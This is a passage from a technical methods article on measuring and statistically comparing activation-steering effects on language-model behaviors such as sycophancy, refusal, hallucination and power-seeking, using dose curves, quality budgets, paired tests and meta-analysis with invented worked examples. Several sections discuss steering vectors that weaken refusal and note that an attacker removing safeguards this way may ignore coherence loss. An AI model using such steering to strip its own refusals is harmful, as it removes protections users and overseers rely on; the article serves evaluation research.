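A comparison can instead fix the change in the target concept and measure the divergence elsewhere, as *FishBack* (2026) does. On GPT-2 Small, CAA caused a median of 1.42 times as much unrelated change as the paper's own method, and a simpler method caused 6.52 times as much. A team could likewise measure how much disturbance it takes to shift each behavior's log-odds by −1. But this comparison excludes prompts on which steering never achieves the chosen change, so a behavior that is hard to steer may appear to need little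 disturbance, judging by the few prompts that remain.

Divergence does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A vector that makes every reply slightly more formal may use up the whole divergence budget without harming anyone, while a rare but serious error adds very little divergence. Divergence is useful for matching doses, but a separate measure of quality is still necessary.

### How probabilities rise and fall with the dose

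Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how word probabilities should change as the steering coefficient grows, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Each word has a score M, its average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering with coefficient α multiplies the word's probability by e^(αM), and the model then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

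Here is an invented example in which a vector for joy acts on three possible next words:

| Coefficient | "okay" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

"Happy" becomes more likely at first and then less likely. A word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities, and that average rises with the coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words rise and then fall in this way, while the words with the highest M keep rising. The combined probability of the two joyful words follows an S-curve, rising from 10% to 26%, 87% and nearly 100%. A test that counts only one word could therefore make steering appear to fail at a dose where the concept as a whole is still becoming more likely.

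They also derive the cost, measured as cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at the correct next word. Near zero, the increase is

½ × α² × the average variance of M

In this range, halving the dose leaves about half the effect and a quarter of the cost. The variance depends on the vector, so two behaviors can have different costs at the same coefficient.

Real language models also normalize their activations, so at very large doses the vector outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models and found the expected quadratic cost at doses near zero and a plateau at large doses. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-curve as the dose increased. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the replies degenerated.

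#### Fifty behaviors on one judge's scale

Bas and Novak found that trait scores rise and then fall as the steering dose increases. They built a vector for each of their 50 behaviors from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the replies for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest ones. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Coherence with steering was similarly low, at 49.3.

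The inverted U doesn't contradict the S-curve, because a model's text can be full of joyful words without a judge finding a joyful person in it. Bas and Novak treated a rating as missing if the judge refused or gave too little probability to any number, so the averages at high doses may cover only the more readable replies.

The shape of the curve varied by category. Misalignment behaviors peaked lower than personas and declined sooner, as did personality traits. An average over many coefficients mixes usable doses with damaging ones, and it lowers scores more for behaviors with narrower peaks. The peak trait score together with the coherence at that dose would be more useful for ranking.

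Bas and Novak don't describe rescaling their vectors to a common length, which may affect another of their findings. For the "Vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, which they attribute to better vectors. But the difference between the positive and negative activations also shrank as they added examples. A shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to change the activations by the same amount, so these vectors may have worked best at higher coefficients partly because they were shorter.

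### Slope, midpoint and maximum

Once doses share a unit, a team can reduce each dose-response curve to a few numbers. Suppose the fall in each behavior, in percentage points, is

E × d/(d + D)

where d is the relative dose, E is the largest possible fall and D is the dose that achieves half of it. Both behaviors start at 70%. For sycophancy, E is 30 and D is 0.05, and for refusal they are 60 and 0.20. Both vectors cost 1 point of coherence at a dose of 0.05, 4 points at 0.10 and 16 points at 0.20.

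| Summary | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope, in points per 0.01 of dose | 6 | 3 |
| Dose for half the largest effect | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Fall when the coherence budget is 1 point | 15 | 12 |
| Fall when the budget is 4 points | 20 | 20 |
| Fall when the budget is 16 points | 24 | 30 |
| Largest possible fall | 30 | 60 |

Sycophancy changes more than refusal at low doses, but refusal overtakes it at a dose of 0.10. A company that can't accept any visible loss of quality should rank sycophancy first. A researcher testing whether someone could remove a safeguard by force should look at the bottom rows of the table, because an attacker may not care about coherence.

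The initial slope makes sense only where the curve is close to a straight line, as it tends to be in the range of constant log-odds shifts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces a curve with its slope only if a straight line explains at least 90% of the variation. Blas and colleagues fitted lines to 130 curves, each running from zero to the best dose for a personality trait. The line explained at least 85% of the variation in 89% of the curves, but at least 95% of the variation in only 48% of them.

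The dose that produces half the largest effect is a measure from pharmacology called the EC50. It ranks behaviors badly when their largest effects differ, since a behavior that steering could move by only two points might move one point at a tiny dose and rank first. It's safer to compare the doses needed for a fixed change. In the example, a 10-point fall takes a dose of 0.025 for sycophancy and 0.04 for refusal.

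*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* shows why comparing effects at one dose isn't enough. The study steered models in chat and in agents that use tools, then divided the agent effect by the chat effect. In all five cases the study could score, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Comparing EC50s gave more consistent results, but only when they were compared as ratios. Gemma 3 12B had an EC50 of 2,320 in chat and 1,434 in the agent, while Qwen 2.5 7B had EC50s of 33.0 and 20.6 for the same kind of steering. The differences are 886 and 12, but both agents needed about 62% of the chat dose.

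Automatic curve fitting can also put the midpoint in the wrong place. In one OLMo model, the agent's response reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43 as the output collapsed. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, where the response was already falling. This made the agent look much harder to steer than the chat model, but it looked slightly easier when judged by the dose at which the response first crossed one half. The study excluded that case. It also fitted a curve only if there were at least five doses, spanning a fourfold range with the midpoint inside it.

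For some behaviors, the dose-response curve is not worth summarizing. In the 35-billion-parameter model mentioned above, steering toward persistence or careful handling of risk suppressed the model's usual action but did not produce a different one at any dose. In these cases, a larger drop in the usual action would be a sign of damage rather than control.

### What a quality budget covers

Raj sets a strict limit on lost accuracy. A coefficient qualifies only if, on all three benchmarks, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is no lower than −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, depending on the budget. A smaller benchmark has wider intervals, so it permits only weaker doses even if the true damage is the same. Comparisons between two behaviors should therefore use the same benchmark questions for both.

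If the budget is too small, there can be no steering effect to compare. Across Raj's 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction, the best permitted choice was not to steer at all in 32 cases with a budget of 1 point, but in only one case with a budget of 3 points.

An intervention that stays within the budget can still reduce abilities the budget doesn't cover. At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on a set of math word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

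The SteerScope suite, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026, prices damage more broadly. It tracks eleven measures:

- relevance, fluency and the ability to follow instructions
- general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- success of jailbreak attacks and refusal of harmless requests

The suite divides the loss on each measure by the length of that measure's scale, then averages the eleven results with equal weight. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of the scale. A team could steer two behaviors until each reaches a composite of 0.05, then compare the effects.

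The average can hide a severe loss on one measure. If fluency fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, the composite would be 1/11, or 0.09, about the same as a nine-point loss on every measure. Gains on some measures can also cancel losses on others. Combining the composite with a limit on the worst single measure, as Raj does, would prevent both problems.

When comparing sycophancy with refusal, the team should also leave needless refusal out of the eleven measures for both behaviors. If a vector reduces needless refusal, its intended effect improves that measure and makes its side effects look smaller. The team should keep jailbreak success, since complying with more attacks is a real side effect of weakening refusal.

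Because equal weighting is a choice, the study also tried a million random sets of weights. Its main finding was that no steering method made a model express a concept more strongly than a written prompt did without also doing more damage. This held in over 99.8% of draws when all sets of weights were equally likely. When a few measures carried most of the weight, it held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A company that cares about only one or two kinds of damage could therefore reach a different conclusion.

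### Prompting as a yardstick

Fine-tuning has already served as a measured limit for the headroom-normalized change. A prompt that tells the model to show the behavior can do the same job, and it is the obvious alternative to steering. With all replies scored on the same rubric, the calculation is

share = (steered − baseline)/(prompted − baseline)

A share of 100% means steering has as much effect as asking. The formula removes constant offsets and differences in scale between rubrics, so it suits behaviors with no common unit.

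Bas and Novak's scores don't include a baseline from the unmodified model. Dividing the steered score by the prompted one gives 103% for misalignment traits (71.3 against 69.4) and 58% for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). If the unmodified model scored 10 on both, subtracting that baseline before dividing would give 103% and 52%, so misalignment traits would probably still rank higher. The baseline matters more where the unmodified model already shows the trait, as it may for agreeableness.

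Blas and colleagues' results show how much the baseline can matter. Their score adds up how far a method can raise and lower five personality traits, with a maximum of 10. A method with no effect scores 6. In Olmo 3.1 32B, steering scored 8.5 and prompting 7.3, which they report as a 16% gain for steering. Measured from 6, steering raised the score by 2.5 and prompting by 1.3, so steering's effect was 92% larger.

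This yardstick is weak because prompts work better for some behaviors than for others. Chat models are trained to decline requests to deceive or manipulate, so a prompt asking for such behavior may fail where a vector succeeds. In Bas and Novak's data, prompting scored almost 20 points lower on misalignment traits than on personality traits, personas or public figures. Steering may therefore look more successful on misalignment partly because prompting does worse there. In an extreme case, where the baseline is 10, the prompt reaches 15 and steering reaches 60, steering's gain is 1,000% of the prompt's.

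Bas and Novak used one short template that told the model who it was and then asked the question. A team should try several prompts for each behavior and report how often the model refused them. If even the best prompt barely moves the score, the team should not compute a share of its effect, but can report the raw scores or use another reference. Kelkar and colleagues expressed their persona vectors' effect as a share of CAA's, 68% on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. This avoids refusals but makes the result depend on the quality of the CAA vector.

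The steering side of the fraction also depends on effort. An earlier study found that prompting beat steering for personality traits. Blas and colleagues used similar vectors but kept raising the dose, and steering beat prompting in 11 of 14 models. They stopped when average fluency dropped below 95% of its unsteered value, when more than 5% of replies fell below 90% of that value, or when the model kept repeating the same replies. Their result doesn't conflict with SteerScope's, because loss of fluency was the only side effect they limited.

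### Searching equally hard for both behaviors

Researchers usually try many layers and coefficients and report the best result. The best score tends to reflect luck as well as a good setting, so it overstates the setting's true effect. The overstatement grows with the number of settings tried and the noise in each result, so it can distort a comparison between behaviors that differ in either.

Raj's data had 300 prompts for choosing the sycophancy settings and 92 for refusal. Suppose 20 settings for each behavior all have a true effect of 10 points, with standard errors of 2.5 points for sycophancy and 4.5 for refusal. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring setting will, on average, appear to have an effect of 14.7 points for sycophancy and 18.4 for refusal. Refusal would look easier to steer only because it was tested on fewer prompts. In practice, settings tested on the same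 prompts share much of their error, so this overestimate would be smaller.

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Raj fixed each layer and coefficient before running the final test, and didn't change them if the result was disappointing. The average effect hardly changed, from 0.125 on the prompts used for choosing to 0.124 on new ones. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 chosen settings still had a clear effect on the behavior, but only 9 stayed within the budget on new benchmark questions. Choosing the most effective dose that appears to be within the budget favors doses whose cost was underestimated by chance. Raj adds that the cautious intervals may also explain some of the failures. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests.

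The prompts used to test a coefficient must not also be used to choose it. Kelkar and colleagues chose coefficients on half of their questions and tested on the other half, but they repeated the split several times and combined the choices. As a result, 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test had also been used to choose a coefficient in another split. The overlap is small, and a single split would have avoided it.

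Both behaviors should get an equal search, with the same number of layers, the same range of relative doses and the same rule for stopping. The layers and coefficients themselves can differ. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for all 50 behaviors, but acknowledged that other layers might suit some of them better. In Raj's search, the best layer in Llama 2 was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviors. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that a uniform boost produced gibberish for some features and was too weak for others, and calibrated the strength for each feature instead. If the best dose for either behavior is the largest tested, the team should extend the range for both.

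SteerScope searched over 14 strengths for most steering methods but only one for prompting. It also reports choosing each method's preferred strength on the same prompts it used for scoring. Both choices favored steering, which strengthens the conclusion that steering didn't beat prompting.

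## Testing whether two behaviors really differ

Even when two behaviors get equal doses and an equal search, the gap between their effects may be due to chance, because each effect comes from a limited number of prompts. Researchers often check for this in the wrong way. They test each effect separately, find that one is statistically significant and the other isn't, and conclude that the effects differ. (By the usual convention, an effect is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.)

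The title of Gelman and Stern's 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*, describes the error. In a blog post with almost the same title, Gelman gives the example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so a difference that large would not be unusual if the true effects were equal.

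The mistake can also occur with p-values far from the 5% threshold. Gelman's *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most people consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most ignore. If they come from two identical experiments, the estimates differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

In steering, the mistake can even make the smaller effect look like the larger one. Suppose the team in the invented case had tested refusal on only 50 prompts, and refusals fell from 4 to 1. The rates are still 8% and 2% and the log-odds shift is still −1.45, but its standard error is 1.14, so it isn't significant. Sycophancy's smaller shift of −0.85, measured on 200 prompts, has a standard error of 0.21 and is clearly significant. If the team reported that "steering works on sycophancy but not on refusal", that contrast would come from the difference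 in sample sizes.

*Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 111 of them, the researchers had only tested the effect separately in males and females. Only 48 had compared the two effects and found a difference that supported the title. Another 18 reported that the difference was not significant but made the claim anyway.

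### The test on the difference

The correct test divides the difference between the two effects by its own standard error:

z = (effect 1 − effect 2) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Adding the squared standard errors assumes that the two estimates' errors are independent, which is reasonable when each behavior has its own prompts. If both behaviors are scored on the same prompts, the team should subtract one change from the other on each prompt and use the standard error of the mean difference.

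In the invented case, suppose first that each condition used a fresh set of 200 prompts. The standard error of a percentage-point change is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n). The standard error of a log-odds shift is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a, b, c and d are the numbers of replies with and without the behavior, before and after steering.

| | Percentage-point change | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|
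| Sycophancy (SE) | −20 (4.8) | −0.85 (0.21) |
| Refusal (SE) | −6 (2.2) | −1.45 (0.57) |
| Difference (SE) | 14 (5.3) | 0.60 (0.61) |
| Larger effect | Sycophancy | Refusal |
| 95% interval for the difference | 4 to 24 | −0.59 to 1.79 |
| z | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The team can conclude that steering changed a larger share of replies on the sycophancy test, but not which behavior moved further in log-odds, because the interval includes both a modestly larger shift for sycophancy and a much larger one for refusal. The interval is wide mainly because only four steered replies were refusals, and that small count contributes 0.25 of the total variance of 0.37, or about two thirds. The team should also choose its scale before looking at the results, because otherwise it can report whichever one gives a significant difference.

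#### Overlapping intervals and equivalence

Some researchers instead compare the two effects' intervals by eye. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests treating two results as different if their intervals don't overlap, the comparison as inconclusive if they overlap partly, and the results as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other.

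The equivalence rule is unsafe. In the invented case, the 95% interval for sycophancy's log-odds shift is −1.26 to −0.44, which lies inside refusal's interval of −2.56 to −0.34. Under the rule, the two shifts would count as equivalent, although they could differ by as much as 1.79. Refusal's interval is wide enough to contain sycophancy's only because there is so little refusal data.

To show that two effects are about equal, a team must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as 0.3 in log-odds, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, and also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference when there is none.

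### Running the same prompts with and without steering

Running the same prompts in both conditions makes the estimates more precise. Suppose that 50 of the 200 sycophancy prompts changed in the intended direction and 10 in the other. For refusal, 14 changed in the intended direction and 2 in the other. The totals are the same as before. If b prompts lost the behavior and c gained it, the standard error of the change in the rate is

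√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For sycophancy, this is √(60 − 8)/200, or 3.6 points instead of 4.8, and for refusal it is 2.0 points instead of 2.2. The standard error of the 14-point difference falls from 5.3 to 4.1 points, and its interval narrows to between 6 and 22 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing removes the variation that both conditions share. Pairing helps little for refusal because only two prompts produced a refusal in both conditions, which left little shared variation to remove.

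The log-odds comparison is still inconclusive with pairing. Its standard error falls only from 0.61 to 0.54, because there are just four steered refusals, and the interval, −0.45 to 1.66, still includes zero.

Readers can't do the paired calculation from the published rates alone, which is another reason to publish how many prompts changed in each direction.

### Variation that the simple formulas miss

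#### Several replies to each prompt

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise due to a model's random answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of many models on many benchmarks, the noise from random answers was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question can reduce the total noise a lot. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

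But ten replies to one prompt provide less information than one reply to each of ten prompts. Suppose that random variation among replies to the same prompt accounts for 60% of the variance in the sycophancy changes. Averaging ten replies per prompt in each condition would reduce the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.4. Treating all 2,000 pairs of replies as independent would give 1.1, less than half the correct figure.

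Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but may not make the estimate more precise. Miller describes a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0, which triples the variance between questions.

#### Prompts that share a template or topic

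If a team writes ten versions of each of 20 questions, the 200 prompts contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results from the same cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on math problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score across random draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten.

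For a comparison of steering effects, ρ should be the correlation between the changes, not between the raw scores, because pairing already removes differences in baseline between topics. If ρ is 0.2 for both behaviors and each topic has ten prompts, the design effect is 2.8, which multiplies the standard errors by 1.67. The 14-point difference then has a standard error of 6.9 and an interval from about 1 to 27 points, so the result is much less certain than in the paired calculation.

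#### A different vector for the same behavior

A steering vector depends on the examples used to build it. If the effect of sycophancy steering had a standard deviation of 6 points across vectors built from different examples, an estimate of the method's average effect from one vector would have a standard error of √(3.6² + 6²), or 7.0 points. With ten vectors tested on the same prompts, the standard error would be about 4.1 points.

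There is some evidence that a vector's direction stabilizes with enough data. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) built vectors for Arabic dialects from 1,000 to 12,000 sentence pairs and found that their directions stabilized by 4,000. CAA studies commonly use only hundreds of pairs. The vectors also agreed partly because the largest sample contained the pairs used in the smaller ones. Vectors with different directions can still have similar effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors built with seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall.

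Whether this variation belongs in the standard error depends on the claim. A company choosing between two finished vectors can ignore it, but a researcher who claims that CAA works better on sycophancy than on refusal needs to include it, because another team's vectors would differ. The same distinction applies to prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the broader population of questions they represent, and the intervals for the second are wider.

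#### Errors by the judge

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same item across runs, even at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four judge models repeatedly at this setting and found that verdicts changed at rates from 0.13% for one judge to between 5% and 10% for another.

Random errors do more than add noise, because they also shrink effects, and they shrink log-odds shifts most when a behavior is rare. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of replies:

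| | True rates | Measured rates | True shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50% to 30% | 50% to 32% | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| Refusal | 8% to 2% | 12.2% to 6.8% | −1.45 | −0.64 |

The judge's errors reverse the ranking, and testing more prompts would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. The team can have people label a sample of replies, estimate how often the judge errs in each direction, and correct the rates. It should do this separately for steered and unsteered replies, since steering may change the style of replies in ways that affect the judge's error rates.

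Judges also disagree with one another. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes 73% of the variance in one average safety score to terms involving the judge. Most of this variance would cancel in a steering comparison if each judge were equally strict with steered and unsteered replies, but not if one judge saw a larger effect than another. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt versions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompt versions and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

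### Resampling the right unit

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at random, with replacement. It works for any effect measure, but it gives the right answer only if it draws whole independent units. Gao and colleagues, for example, resampled complete groups of test items that shared a setting and a behavior. For two behaviors tested on prompts from several topics, the procedure is:

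1. Draw as many sycophancy topics as the test contains, allowing repeats. Each topic brings all its prompts, with their steered and unsteered replies.
2. Do the same for refusal.
3. Calculate both effects and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If the team has several vectors for each behavior, it should resample those as well. With only two or three judges, it is better to report the difference under each one, because that is too few to estimate how much judges vary in general.

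The bootstrap also needs enough topics. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time on a set of coding tasks drawn from just two software projects. It worked better to estimate ρ from earlier data on other questions and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on one attempt per problem, these wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

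### A multilevel model with a behavior-by-steering term

The multilevel logistic model for one behavior extends to two with a variable B, which is 0 for sycophancy prompts and 1 for refusal prompts:

log-odds for prompt i = b₀ + b₁z + b₂B + b₃(z × B) + uᵢ + sᵢz

As before, z is 0 without steering and 1 with it, while uᵢ and sᵢ let each prompt have its own baseline and its own response to steering. The shift is b₁ for sycophancy and b₁ + b₃ for refusal, so the behavior-by-steering term b₃ is the difference between the two effects. The test is whether the interval for b₃ excludes zero.

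Without the prompt terms, the model reproduces the simple calculation, with b₀ = 0, b₁ = −0.85, b₂ = −2.44 and b₃ = −0.60. The standard error of b₃ is 0.61, as found earlier for separate prompts. With the prompt terms, b₃ compares average shifts per prompt, which can differ from the overall shifts because odds ratios are non-collapsible. Rough estimates of these shifts from the counts of prompts that changed are ln(10/50) = −1.61 for sycophancy and ln(2/14) = −1.95 for refusal, a difference of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.83.

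The team can add similar terms for topics and vectors. To estimate the vector term, it needs several vectors per behavior. With only one each, the team can't tell whether a behavior is easy to steer or its vector happens to be good. Two behaviors are also too few to estimate how much steering effects vary across behaviors in general (tau).

These models gain precision by making more assumptions. NIST found they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, provided the model fitted the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a standard multilevel model assumes the same variance for all clusters, while clustered standard errors also work when some clusters are more repetitive than others. If the two methods disagree, the clusters probably differ in how repetitive they are.

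Bayesian versions also need prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives the standard deviation between domains a 95% chance of being below 0.2 in log-odds. Their thousands of answers easily outweighed this prior, and the model's estimated accuracy was 47% in one domain and 84% in the other. Four steered refusals would be too few to outweigh it, so using the same prior would pull refusal's results toward sycophancy's, even though the two baselines differ by 2.4 in log-odds.

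Researchers can use a model fitted in log-odds to estimate effects on rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted a multilevel logistic model to data from a trial of AI help with laboratory tasks, simulated outcomes from the model, and calculated risk ratios from the simulations. A steering team could use the same method to calculate the difference between two behaviors' percentage-point changes.

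### When a count is zero

If steering had removed all 16 refusals, the log-odds shift would be minus infinity and the usual standard error for the steered rate would be zero, as if the team were certain that the model never refuses.

The traditional remedy is a continuity correction, which adds a small constant to each of the four counts. The estimated shift depends heavily on the constant. Adding 1 gives −2.9, adding 0.5 gives −3.6, and adding 0.1 gives −5.2. Firth's penalized regression, which pulls extreme estimates toward zero, is equivalent to adding 0.5 in this table, but it also works in models with more variables.

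Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian calculation for small samples. With S occurrences in n prompts, and every rate considered equally likely beforehand, the plausible rates follow the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S)

For 0 refusals in 200, this gives a 95% interval of about 0% to 1.8%. To compare behaviors, the team draws a random rate from the distribution for each of the four conditions, calculates the difference in log-odds shifts, and repeats this thousands of times. (This version treats the conditions as independent. Bowyer and colleagues also give one for paired data.)

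The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion. With 0.5 added to each count and the usual standard error, refusal's lead over sycophancy is 2.7, with an interval from −0.1 to 5.6, which includes zero. The Bayesian interval is about 0.6 to 5.8, which excludes zero.

The Bayesian interval is more believable here. If refusal had shifted by the same amount as sycophancy, the refusal rate would have fallen from 8% to about 3.6%, and the chance of seeing no refusals in 200 prompts would have been less than one in a thousand. The corrected interval doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if the uncertainty were symmetric. Zero refusals in 200 prompts is strong evidence against a rate of 4% but hardly limits how low the rate could be.

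Zeros can also appear in bootstrap samples when the original data have none. With four steered refusals among 200 prompts, about 1.8% of bootstrap samples contain no steered refusals and produce an infinite shift. Dropping those samples would bias the interval toward smaller effects.

### How many prompts a rare behavior needs

Sample-size formulas start from the smallest difference a team wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, the number of prompts per condition is about

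n = 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the number of prompts times the variance of the difference in effects. To detect the 14-point difference between the percentage-point changes, the team needs about 220 separate prompts per condition, or 135 if it runs the same prompts with and without steering.

Log-odds comparisons need far more prompts. The table assumes separate prompts for each condition, a sycophancy rate that falls from 50% to 30%, and a second behavior with a true shift of −1.45:

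| Baseline of the second behavior | Prompts to detect its own shift | Prompts to detect that its shift is 0.60 larger than sycophancy's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 420 |
| 20% | 95 | 740 |
| 8% | 240 | 1,590 |
| 2% | 980 | 5,860 |

The numbers are rough, especially where the expected count of steered occurrences is only about five. Even so, a test large enough to detect each effect may be much too small to compare them. At a baseline of 8%, the comparison needs more than six times as many prompts.

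The team could get the same precision with 18% fewer prompts in total by using about 1,900 refusal prompts and 700 sycophancy prompts per condition instead of 1,590 of each. Finding prompts with a higher baseline would help more. If the unsteered model refused half the refusal prompts, 420 would be enough.

All these figures are for a single comparison chosen in advance. A team that tests seven behaviors has 21 pairs to compare, and the largest gap among them will often be partly due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this across every pair, including pairs the researcher might not have reported. Under Holm's method, one of its two options, the smallest of the 21 p-values must be below 0.05/21, or 0.0024, to count as significant. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at that threshold takes almost twice as many prompts.

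## Summarizing many behaviors with meta-analysis

Testing behaviors in pairs can show which ones differ, but not how much steering effects vary across behaviors in general or what to expect from a behavior nobody has steered yet. Medical researchers use meta-analysis to answer the same questions about a treatment tested in many trials. A steering team can use it too, by treating each behavior as a study with one effect and one standard error.

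Suppose the team in the invented case steers three more behaviors. The table gives each log-odds shift in the intended direction, so a positive number means that steering did what the team wanted:

| Behavior | Shift | Standard error | Weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.21 | 22.7 | 0.5 |
| Needless refusal | 1.45 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Hallucination | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
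| Myopia | 1.60 | 0.25 | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| Power-seeking | 0.10 | 0.22 | 20.7 | 7.5 |

All five results have to use the same effect measure. The choice of measure affects how much the behaviors seem to differ, just as it affected how much groups of patients seemed to differ in the blood-pressure figures from Colnet and colleagues. In the Cochrane Handbook chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against picking whichever measure makes the results most alike, because this can make the average look more precise than it is.

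### Q, I-squared and tau

The calculation starts with a weighted average that gives precise estimates more influence. With yᵢ for the shift of behavior i and SEᵢ for its standard error:

wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

M = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here M is 0.70. Cochran's Q then adds up the squared distances from this average, each measured in standard errors:

Q = Σ wᵢ × (yᵢ − M)²

Q is 24.9. If all five behaviors had the same true shift, Q would average k − 1 = 4, where k is the number of behaviors, and would reach 24.9 by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. Myopia and power-seeking account for over 80% of Q. Refusal is further from the average than power-seeking is, but it adds little to Q because its standard error is large.

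I-squared is the share of Q in excess of what sampling error would produce:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 20.9/24.9 = 84%

Tau, the standard deviation of the true shifts, comes from the same excess, converted back to log-odds:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ) = 20.9/66.5 = 0.314

So the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of tau is 0.56. This method is the simplest of several, and Deeks and colleagues report that others perform better in simulations. They add that the choice of method can change the estimated heterogeneity substantially but seldom matters much for the average effect. In this example, the Paule–Mandel method, one of the better ones, gives a similar estimate of 0.57.

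If Q is below k − 1, I-squared and tau are both set to zero by convention, but the behaviors may still differ in how steerable they are. For sycophancy and refusal alone, Q is 0.98, just under the expected value of 1, so both measures are zero. However, the 95% interval for the difference between those two shifts ran from −0.59 to 1.79. With so few data, an estimate of zero means only that sampling error could explain the whole gap.

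### Why I-squared doesn't show how much behaviors differ

I-squared can also be written as

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ is a typical standard error, about 0.25 in the example. More prompts make σ smaller, so I-squared rises even if the behaviors are no more different than before. The table compares the original results with two variations. In one, the team gets the same five shifts from four times as many prompts, which halves every standard error. In the other, all the shifts and standard errors are a tenth as large.

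| | Original | Standard errors halved | Everything a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-squared | 84% | 96% | 84% |
| Tau | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| 95% prediction interval | −1.2 to 2.8 | −1.2 to 3.0 | −0.12 to 0.28 |

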